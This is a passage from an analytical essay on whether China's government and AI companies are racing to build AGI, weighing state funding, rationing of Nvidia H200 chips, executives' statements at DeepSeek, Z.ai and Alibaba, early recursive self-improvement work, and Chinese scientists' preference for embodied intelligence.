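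Local officials, at least, were pleased with the results. At the end of July, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) promoted Z.ai as the world's first listed company centred on AGI. National officials' priorities seem to have changed less. Two months after K3, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Inside China's mind on AI* that they were still "laser-focused" on getting AI into use across the economy in ways they could monitor and steer.

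DeepSeek is the hardest lab to treat as separate from the state, because the state now owns part of it. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on an expectation of long-term state support. DeepSeek's founder openly wants AGI, so the state is at least willing to be associated with that goal. The shareholding alone doesn't show why the state invested. It may have wanted to get AGI sooner, to have a say over a company that had become a national symbol, or to keep the company's technology and staff in China.

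## Whether money, chips and organisation look like a race

Praising AI in a speech costs a leader nothing, but money and scarce chips committed to one goal aren't available for another. What Beijing gives up for AI is therefore better evidence of its intentions than what its leaders say. Even a costly choice can have several motives, so the most telling ones are those that make sense only if AGI is near and being first matters. A government that believed both would probably do most of the following:

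- pay for frontier training on a large scale, with money that doesn't have to earn a quick return
- concentrate the best chips in a few laboratories
- direct the leading companies and researchers, or combine their work
- keep its strongest models away from rivals

The American government doesn't do all of this either, since private companies pay for most frontier training in the United States. It is fairer to compare Chinese companies with American companies, and to judge the Chinese government by how it uses the resources it controls.

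### The debate in early 2025

The Believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate cited two large spending commitments. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state bank, promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. Alibaba then committed 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten years. The Believer thought Chinese companies would be building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were, if export controls allowed it.

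The Skeptic replied that the Bank of China's $28 billion a year also had to cover robots, new materials and much else, while Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, planned to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba planned to spend $17.5 billion a year, but in 2024 Amazon had spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. An AGI funding round at the industry ministry had aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips. China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, but they were scattered across small clusters and many were underused. The Skeptic concluded that China's problem was a lack of belief in AGI rather than a lack of chips.

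ChinaTalk's editors mostly agreed. They found no AGI moonshot and no "whole nation" effort to centralise resources, though they thought DeepSeek's success might be starting to change that. Many of the numbers in the debate are now out of date.

### State funds and their terms

The government's main fund for AI companies is not very big. Ma and Tan (2025) report in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry and finance ministries gave it 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The latest round of the state's semiconductor fund is nearly six times as large, at 344 billion yuan. AI companies in Beijing alone raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

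Much more state money reaches AI through government guidance funds, which use public capital to draw private investors into favoured industries. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their total commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related companies. In 2024 the state supplied 82% of the new money in Chinese venture capital funds.

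However, the terms of this funding are poorly suited to a race to AGI. National funds nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but they pass their money to regional funds, which often pass it to private managers. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Many require companies to bring investment back to the local economy. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals oblige the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as listing its shares by a set date. Wang finds that by the time the money reaches a company, investors often want a return within three to five years.

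That is less of a problem for a robot maker than for a laboratory doing basic research. Chinese start-ups in embodied AI raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Song (2026) reports in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* that the city's newest AI fund, worth 20 billion yuan, is for models that serve a single industry. Trivium China also sees Beijing shifting its support for new technologies away from picking winners and towards infrastructure that many companies share.

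Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. That would be about $106 billion a year, slightly more than the Skeptic's figure for Stargate. The report comes from a small trade news site, so the numbers need better confirmation. Even if they are right, the target is for the whole country, and officials could meet it with hundreds of data centres that never train a frontier model.

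### DeepSeek's new money

Private investors have changed their behaviour more than the state has. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, The Information reported. In October it raised nearly $16 billion more, according to the same outlet's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The two rounds total almost three times the national AI fund. The second was mainly to pay for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

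The state's share of the first round was tiny. Company records from July show the national AI fund holding about 0.28% of DeepSeek (Eastmoney, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*, 2026). That stake was worth around $140 million at the June valuation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round and kept control of the company (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the October round, so the state's share has probably grown. But Global Times named Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest prospective investors.

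China's big technology companies are trying to spend heavily too. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards for over $35 billion. The cards are a weaker product that US rules allow. Nvidia may be able to fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The orders show that China's companies would buy far more computing power if they could, so the Skeptic's view of the chip shortage no longer fits them. But the companies may want the cards mostly for running existing models, so the orders aren't evidence that they are chasing AGI.

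### Who gets the chips

DeepSeek is reportedly buying 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, for an estimated $2.56 billion, to use in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). If Huawei delivers them all, the site will have more than the 100,000 chips that the Skeptic said nobody in China was building towards. It won't match an American cluster of that size, because Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the international leaders, according to practitioners who spoke to an Asia Society contributor in July. Liang told investors that the first training chips could arrive in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

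That order is one company's decision, perhaps with official encouragement. Imports of Nvidia's H200 chip are better evidence of what the government wants, because officials decide who may have it. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese chip yet matches it for training. The Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Washington had cleared sales to ten companies, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

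In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that they also had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

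The government reserved these chips for training and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors. Giving frontier research priority for the best imported chips is hard to explain if the government cares only about applications. But the allocation is small, and officials divided it among competitors instead of giving one laboratory enough for a very large cluster.

The government hasn't pooled the country's existing computing power either. Wang writes that many data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023, and that developers have abandoned more than 100 projects. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) attributes the slow progress of the national computing network to mismatched power supplies, technical fragmentation and inefficient institutions. Much of the idle equipment may be too old or too weak for frontier training,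 so pooling it might not help much.

### Control over companies and their models

Central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but according to Asia Society, companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. They could hardly refuse if the state were mobilising the industry for a national emergency. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance still develop rival models with their own researchers, and there is no public sign of a joint project.

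Beijing has also let companies give away strong models. DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were all released with open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could have stopped these releases and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

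Beijing's tolerance of open-weight releases is only weak evidence against a race. A government racing for AGI would normally want to hide its best work, but secrecy matters less to a country that is behind, because American laboratories with stronger models have less to learn from Chinese weights than a weaker rival would. Open release also brings Chinese companies attention, talent and foreign users at a time when they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves, and it helps Beijing's diplomacy. Beijing's tolerance would be stronger evidence if a Chinese model were clearly the best in the world.

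The policy may already be changing. In June and July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which links the talks to Chinese worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Yet leaders of Chinese labs said later in July that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing their models' weights. In August, Webster judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

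ChinaTalk's finding of no whole-nation effort to pool resources for AGI therefore still holds for the government in early December 2026. State money is plentiful but dispersed, officials ration the best imported chips in small lots, and the leading laboratories remain rivals. The finding is weaker for investors. The editors' condition for changing their minds covered major investors as well as the government, and investors have largely met their part by putting more than $23 billion into one laboratory in five months.

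### Low interest or too few chips

Someone who thinks Beijing wants AGI badly can explain much of this by scarcity. Export controls have kept the best chips out since 2022, so a Chinese government could be desperate to build enormous clusters and still have nothing to put in them. Low spending on frontier training would then reflect American policy. (Some Chinese scientists also expect AGI to need much less computing, in which case modest clusters would reveal little about ambition.)

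Even with a shortage of chips, China could combine research teams, keep models secret and give one laboratory first call on the available chips, because none of these steps requires imports. A shortage makes pooling more attractive, since 60,000 good chips are more useful for training one large model when they are in one place. The lack of any visible pooling is therefore evidence of limited urgency, even if the small size of China's clusters is not.

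The H200 is a more direct test, because China could have had more of these chips and mostly turned them down. In early November 2026, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is enough for six clusters of 100,000. Chinese companies badly wanted them, and the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year on the unofficial market, to more than 6 million yuan. Washington wasn't causing the delay, since a senior American official had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

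Beijing's most likely reason is that it doesn't want to depend on American suppliers. Engineers who can get Nvidia chips have little reason to do the tedious work of adapting their software to Huawei's, and Chinese chipmakers need that work done if they are ever to replace Nvidia. DeepSeek has done some of it, and on 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips so that other companies can copy it (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

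This policy slows China down. Asia Society cites projections from the US Congress that China will make a chip as good as the H200 in 2028. A leadership that expected AGI by then, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, would be very unlikely to leave 600,000 H200s in storage to help Huawei. This is the strongest sign in the evidence about money and chips that China's leaders don't hold both beliefs. The policy is still consistent with a longer contest, in which a country that can make its own chips might reasonably accept a slow start.

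Chinese companies also train models abroad, so keeping H200s out of the mainland hurts frontier research less than the pile of chips in Hong Kong suggests. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. Asia Society's contributor found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class hardware, which laboratories access through foreign partners. Chinese officials also have cybersecurity concerns about the H200s, and a government that feared sabotage might refuse them even if it badly wanted AGI.

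Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the easing in July was meant to temporarily relieve a bottleneck in frontier training, so Beijing isn't indifferent to the frontier. How it allocates the remaining chips will be further evidence of whether it is racing. Approving a few more lots of 10,000 for each big internet company would continue the present policy. Sending most of the chips to DeepSeek or a new state laboratory would be the kind of concentration that ChinaTalk's editors looked for in 2025 and didn't find. Beijing will face the same choice on a larger scale when Huawei can make good training chips in quantity, and scarcity will then no longer explain a decision to spread them out.

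## What Chinese AI companies say they are building

The companies that want more of those chips talk about AGI far more openly than the government does. The founders of DeepSeek and Z.ai call it their goal, and the head of Alibaba has described going beyond it. But executives usually speak to investors, customers or possible recruits, which gives them a reason to sound ambitious. Their statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests, or when the company has already acted on them.

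### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng was talking about AGI before there was much money in it. In April 2023 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI" (Fortune, 2025), and a month later it set up DeepSeek, which had no outside investors at the time. When an interviewer asked Liang that May whether DeepSeek would train a general model or one for a field such as finance, he answered, "We're going to do AGI" (English version of 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023).

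Liang Wenfeng's fullest recent statement is the transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, which leaked in July 2026. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang suspended the next funding round, partly out of frustration at online reports of his remarks. His frustration suggests that much of the transcript is genuine, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it and Bloomberg had not verified it when its article was published. Bloomberg separately learned that he had promised investors he would pursue AGI.

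In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says his team is now quite certain that "we need AI to help us build AGI". He says each new model should above all help DeepSeek's staff build the next one faster, with usefulness to everyone else second. The models can't yet do this work alone. Liang thinks the main obstacle is that they lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, and he admits that nobody has found a method that works.

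Liang expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, but he sees no "critical point" at which AGI arrives. He also tells investors that competing labs differ only in time and cost, and that there are too many of them for any one to take most of the profit. He evidently believes in AGI and wants to build it, but he does not describe being first as decisive, at least commercially. Even China's best-known AGI enthusiast therefore doesn't quite fit the definition of a racer.

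ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reaches a similar conclusion from the rest of the leaked minutes. Liang expects America to keep its lead in capability for now, while China drives down the price of AI as it did for other manufactured goods. He doesn't sound as if he is racing against time, and the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

Liang has backed his words with money, personally putting 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into the funding round that closed in June, according to a Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026). The investment also kept him in control of a valuable company, so it isn't proof of idealism. But DeepSeek has been willing to neglect products for research. Last year it considered shutting down its consumer services because it was putting so little effort into them, according to the leaked minutes.

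### Alibaba

Alibaba has set out the most ambitious goal of the companies discussed here. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), gave the main speech at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, titled "The Path Toward ASI". In Geopolitechs' translation, *Alibaba CEO*, he says that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable", that it will free people from 80% of routine work, and that superintelligence comes next.

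Wu described three stages of AI development. AI first learns from people's writing, then acts in the world on their behalf, and finally improves itself. He thought the second stage was starting. In the third, models would build their own training infrastructure, manage their own data and upgrade their own designs. After "that singularity", he said, technology would advance at a speed beyond imagination. The third stage is very close to what American labs mean by recursive self-improvement, though Wu thinks it also requires large amounts of raw data from the physical world.

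He spent much of the rest of the speech on cloud computing, which Alibaba sells. He predicted that the world would have room for only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms, and that tokens, the units of text in which companies sell AI, would be "the electricity of the future". Listeners persuaded by the first half of the speech would have a good reason to become Alibaba customers.

Wu may sincerely want superintelligence, but Alibaba was using most of its computing power for other work, according to Lin Junyang, the technical lead for its Qwen models. At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin said that American labs put a huge amount of computing power into next-generation research, while for "us" just meeting delivery requirements used up most of what was available. (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* has a translation.)

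### Z.ai

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. In an interview shortly before the company went public in January 2026, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a "closed loop" in which an AI acts on the world, learns from the result and modifies its own model. Qian concedes that sceptics may call this hype for the share offering, but points out that other company founders and academics describe much the same design.

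On 8 January, Z.ai's first day of trading in Hong Kong, its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, told staff that the company aimed to become a global leader in large language models that year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Two days later, at AGI-Next, he warned that the gap with America "might still be widening". He said American labs keep most of their models closed, so China's lead in open models had made people feel better but had not narrowed the gap as much as they imagined. His willingness to say this in the first week of trading suggests that he was not just trying to push up the share price.

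In July Tang announced a "Touch High" (摸高) plan to put AGI ahead of short-term revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote to staff, in the translation in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. He named four priorities:

- tasks that take a long time
- agents that can work without supervision
- "fully self-training"
- safety controls that grow with a model's abilities

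Tang called research on how models reach their decisions a major part of the safety work, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The news site 36Kr published the text, in which he calls AGI the end point and short-term profits scenery along the way.

Two days before that letter, Z.ai had raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares, which made it easier for the company to dismiss revenue. Given its huge valuation, investors were arguably also paying for a promise of AGI. The letter is evidence of a real research plan, but it would be a mistake to treat the company's dismissal of revenue as a sacrifice.

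### Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a mostly technical talk at AGI-Next. To explain why AGI development should continue, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Yang defended the pursuit of AGI in general and, in the published summary, said nothing about reaching it before America.

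The other companies are vaguer. Yan Junjie, who runs MiniMax, has said that AGI is inherently multimodal, meaning it must handle images and sound as well as text. ByteDance describes world models, which predict how surroundings respond to an action, as one pathway to AGI. Qian, who collected both statements, also found that many Chinese AI governance researchers still thought only DeepSeek, and perhaps Z.ai, were really pursuing AGI.

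At AGI-Next, Tencent's Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, said China had plenty of excellent engineers but was perhaps held back by a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. He thought Chinese teams could reproduce a method within months once someone had proved that it worked. But they preferred safer problems to continual learning, because they didn't know whether it could be done. Yao wanted China to lead a new approach to AI but wasn't sure that it could.

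Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, is the most prominent person to take the opposite view. According to Qian, Ren argues that China is using AI to solve practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Writers who think Beijing puts applications first can fairly cite him. But Huawei sells equipment to the industries that are supposed to adopt AI, and Ren's view matches the government's AI+ programme. If Wu's speech should be discounted because Alibaba sells cloud computing, so should Ren's remarks.

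### Open talk of self-improvement

Early in 2026, Chinese companies rarely used the term recursive self-improvement, even when their work resembled it. When MiniMax announced its 80% figure for AI-written code in February, it said only that it was approaching "infinite agent scaling". The figure is based on lines of code and leaves out the work of deciding what to build and checking that it works, so it doesn't show how much faster MiniMax was developing its models.

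By September Z.ai was using the term in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. It was raising a further HK$39.3 billion ($5 billion), its third large sum in nine months, and had to explain what the money was for. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* goes through the notice. Z.ai defines "fully self-training" (完全自训练) as training each new GLM model in environments that the previous one built, which forms a loop of recursive self-improvement with three parts:

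- Models generate and filter their own training data, by playing against each other and checking each other's answers, with people making spot checks.
- Agents turn real tasks into training exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the results.
- Models improve the software on which they are trained and run.

The notice is better evidence than a letter to staff, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading a stock exchange. Chinese technology media reported that 60% of the money was for recursive self-improvement, but that share also covers the next GLM model and the computers for training it and serving customers. The notice doesn't give separate amounts. Z.ai also needed its plans to appeal to investors, since it was selling the new shares at HK$714, less than half the July price.

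Tang published a first result on 17 September. Z.ai needed to run a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips with immature software and poor documentation. An agent powered by the related GLM-5.3 helped find bottlenecks, propose fixes and write some of the code. Within two weeks the system was handling all the model's traffic at about three times its initial speed, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026).

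The engineers' main contribution was better feedback. A 20% drop in speed doesn't identify the part of the system at fault, and a full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore gave the agent quick, local checks of whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option ran faster. In one case, the agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

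"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change. The agent had made the model faster and cheaper to run, which is different from making it more intelligent. Tang argues that each task the agent completes can become a training exercise for its successor, Yicai reported. The agent would then be helping to make the next model more intelligent, but Z.ai has yet to show a model improved this way.

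*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper published the same month by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, divides AI self-improvement into five levels. At the first, AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at the second it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At the fifth, it can redesign the whole process of improvement. Z.ai's agent seems to belong around the second level. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers and put three quarters of them in the first two levels, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The researchers treat sustained gains from one generation of models to the next as an unsolved problem.

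The paper presents self-improvement mainly as a milestone, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google classify automated AI research as a danger to monitor. But not all Chinese lab leaders ignore the danger. In November, Tang called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI but warned that it could make human oversight harder (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

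### What Kimi K3 and the GLM models show

The companies' models are harder to fake than their statements. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5, released in February 2026, closely matched the programming ability of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. GLM-5.1 followed in April and could work on one task for more than eight hours. 36Kr reported that by June GLM-5.2 had matched or beaten Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several important measures. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed a month later.

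Some descriptions of the models exaggerate their abilities. Z.ai said GLM-5.1 "self-evolves" during its eight hours of work, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). In context, this appears to mean that the model revises its approach as it works, as any good coding agent must, and not that it rewrites itself.

The releases show that Z.ai and Moonshot want to compete with the best American labs and can come close, but not why they want to. Z.ai moved its resources into coding in early 2025, and a year later the annualised revenue of its model platform had grown sixtyfold, to 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million). Anthropic had also focused on coding, and its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in June 2026. Both a company that cared only about sales and one trying to automate AI research would have wanted to build GLM-5.2.

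The two kinds of company behave differently only when research and sales conflict. DeepSeek chose research when it neglected its chatbot. The Touch High plan commits Z.ai to the same choice, but the company has had little time to show that it will follow through. Kimi K3 doesn't show which Moonshot would choose, because a leading model helps with both research and sales.

### AGI as a business label

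Outside the leading labs, "AGI" often means little more than "AI". The "Way to AGI" community, which runs a giant wiki, claims eight million members. It ranks 26 AI leaders, most of them American, and quotes each one. Qian found that only two of the quotations mention AGI, and that the one from Liang, China's most prominent believer in AGI, is about open source. Of the wiki's 129 recommended foreign sources, three focus explicitly on AGI, while about a third of the most recommended ones are about investment. Qian concludes that for these hobbyists AGI stands for the aura of Silicon Valley and the hope of quick money. Some members use the free wiki to find customers for AI courses costing up to 5,000 yuan ($700).

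The AGI label can also be missing where one would expect it. In 2025, Z.ai and several other companies ran an international contest for AI agents with Way to AGI as a partner, but the contest's website didn't mention AGI.

Executives have more to gain than hobbyists from talking about AGI. In *Topology of "China AI"*, Afra Wang suggests that Chinese founders do so mostly because it brings prestige and government subsidies. An engineer at a large Chinese technology company, whom Wang calls H, agreed and could name only Liang as a real believer. They spoke in 2025, before Tang's Touch High letter, and H might now name more people. Talking about AGI may also help companies hire, since AGI is an obvious candidate for one of the world's hardest problems. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes Liang as saying that the best people want to work on such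 problems.

### From the companies to the leadership

Even if Liang and Tang are sincere, their ambitions would be evidence of the leadership's only if officials knew about them, funded them, allowed them and gave the companies some direction towards AGI. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

The companies have access to officials. Liang has met Xi, and H told Afra Wang that ministries routinely ask industry for its views and that any leading company has direct channels to them. Senior officials therefore very probably know that DeepSeek and Z.ai want to build AGI. They also hear from people like Ren, and nothing public shows whom they find more convincing.

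Chinese AI companies receive some state money, but much more private money. In DeepSeek's first funding round, the national AI fund invested a twentieth as much as Liang and a tenth as much as Tencent. Liang reportedly told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk interprets this as reassurance that he would manage the company's finances carefully. It wasn't literally true, since the state fund did invest. Z.ai raised its billions on the Hong Kong stock market. Much of its business is with state customers, but a government office that buys an AI system to handle paperwork isn't deliberately funding AGI.

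Permission is the best supported of the four. Six weeks after his Hangzhou speech, Wu repeated his stages from AGI to superintelligence at the government-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen (Zhang, 2025). H also said that DeepSeek needs approval from the Party's propaganda officials in Hangzhou for its public communications. If so, officials could easily stop such talk and have chosen not to stop Wu or Tang. The leadership is evidently comfortable with companies pursuing AGI, but it is equally comfortable with Ren's scepticism, so its tolerance doesn't show which it prefers.

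The most important question is whether the government directs these companies, and the evidence that it does is weak. In the transcript, Liang complains that too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model and spreading resources thin. He expects low profits to drive most of them out, leaving three or four, and he doesn't mention any government plan to combine them. His researchers choose their own projects for about half their working time. These details don't suggest a laboratory under orders to reach AGI first.

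Beijing's influence is easier to see in the choice of chips. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry, and he spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing how China would escape its dependence on foreign chips. Z.ai chose to demonstrate self-improvement on Chinese chips. Both companies are serving the government's stated goal of self-reliance, which it has backed by holding up imports.

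Company statements can also understate China's interest in AGI because, as Qian points out, labs can automate their programming without mentioning AGI. Z.ai now talks openly about self-improvement, but a rival could do the same research and describe it as building a better coding tool. The government could even speed up this research without meaning to. An official can subsidise coding agents under AI+ without having any opinion about AGI, and MiniMax can still use those agents to build its next model.

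## How Chinese scientists expect AGI to arrive

Z.ai's agent improves AI by working on software. Many of China's senior AI scientists think software alone won't produce general intelligence, because people acquire theirs by moving around, handling things and seeing what happens. They expect AI to reach human level only once it also learns by acting through a body, which they call embodied intelligence (具身智能). Learning this way would probably be slow, which matters for the debate over whether Beijing sees AGI as a race.

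### Learning through a body

The "closed loop" that Zhang Peng of Z.ai described is typical of this view, as Qian notes. A robot that has to pick up a glass in an unfamiliar kitchen would go through it like this:

1. The robot perceives the glass through several senses at once, such as sight and touch.
2. The robot's world model predicts what would happen if it gripped harder or lifted from another angle. A reasoning model works through steps in words, whereas a world model works through possible states of the world.
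3. The robot acts.
4. The system compares the result with the prediction and corrects itself before the next attempt.

The second step has become a research priority. In January 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab, forecast that AI would move from predicting the next word to predicting the world's next state, according to Huanqiu's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026).

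Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and submitted a paper on the subject less than three months later. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper as strategic advice, so it is probably close to what Zheng tells officials. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a system trained on a fixed dataset does badly with anything outside it. A program that recognises objects may fail on a new one, while an embodied system can interact with the object and adjust.

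They also explain why progress is hard. Robots can practise in simulations, but the real world is far more complex, so what they learn often doesn't carry over. Good data on touch, movement and three-dimensional space is also very scarce.

American labs expect a faster loop, in which AI recursively improves itself through software. Qian cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for fully automated AI that builds its own successor in 2028. If they are right, the first lab to start the loop could quickly get far ahead of the others. This is a large part of why being first seems decisive to people in Washington and San Francisco.

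Google DeepMind and other Western labs also build world models, but Qian argues that many Chinese researchers see these models as preparation for giving AI a body and rarely expect automated coding to be enough to reach AGI.

### CSET's study of Chinese critics

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by ten senior Chinese scientists on what they think is wrong with language models as a route to AGI. Zhu Song-Chun of the Beijing institute for AGI compared China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said the models need too much data and computing power, reason poorly and don't know when they are wrong. Zeng Yi thought AI should copy the structure of the brain.

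Others were less dismissive of language models. Tang Jie of Z.ai and Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder, expected larger models to keep improving, but thought AGI would also require a body and ideas from biology. The ten agreed that language models alone weren't enough, but only some thought the models were a dead end.

The CSET team then searched for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, about both AGI and language models. They found 78 and discarded 15 as off topic. A specialist reviewed the other 63 and picked out 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses. The proposed remedies included extra modules, brain-like structures, training in real environments and new kinds of chip.

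Hannas and colleagues concluded that major parts of China's AI community doubted that language models would reach AGI and were considering or pursuing alternatives, with state backing. They thought this could give China an advantage, as its early state investment in solar panels had, and urged Washington to fund alternatives too.

The statements are good evidence that these doubts were common among senior academics. The papers are weaker evidence, because Zhu is an author of six of the 24 and several of the others try to make language models work better, including one by Tang and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. The study also doesn't compare these papers with the much larger effort to build bigger models.

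Hannas and colleagues' technical argument has held up poorly. They saw no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge in language models, but by July 2025 Zheng and colleagues were writing that it had emerged spontaneously in DeepSeek's R1.

### Disagreements about the body

Even the scientists who want AI to have a body disagree about when it needs one. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who has worked on embodied AI since the 1980s, expects language models to interact with people first, then agents to act in virtual worlds, and finally robots to learn in the physical world. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab also puts the body last, according to Qian. Both see today's chatbots and coding agents as early steps toward AI with a body.

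Zhu starts with an agent that has a simulated body. He told the broadcaster CGTN that the agent, Tongtong, began in a small room with some toys on a table. His team then added a three-bedroom flat with a family, a kindergarten and finally a town, where Tongtong has to question different people to solve problems (via Geopolitechs).

They also disagree about language models. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks large models will remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots. Zheng's position is similar. His team calls the combination of large models and embodied intelligence "one of the effective routes" to general AI. (The paper's English abstract makes embodied intelligence sound more important than the Chinese does, turning "one of the key paths" into "a dominant way".)

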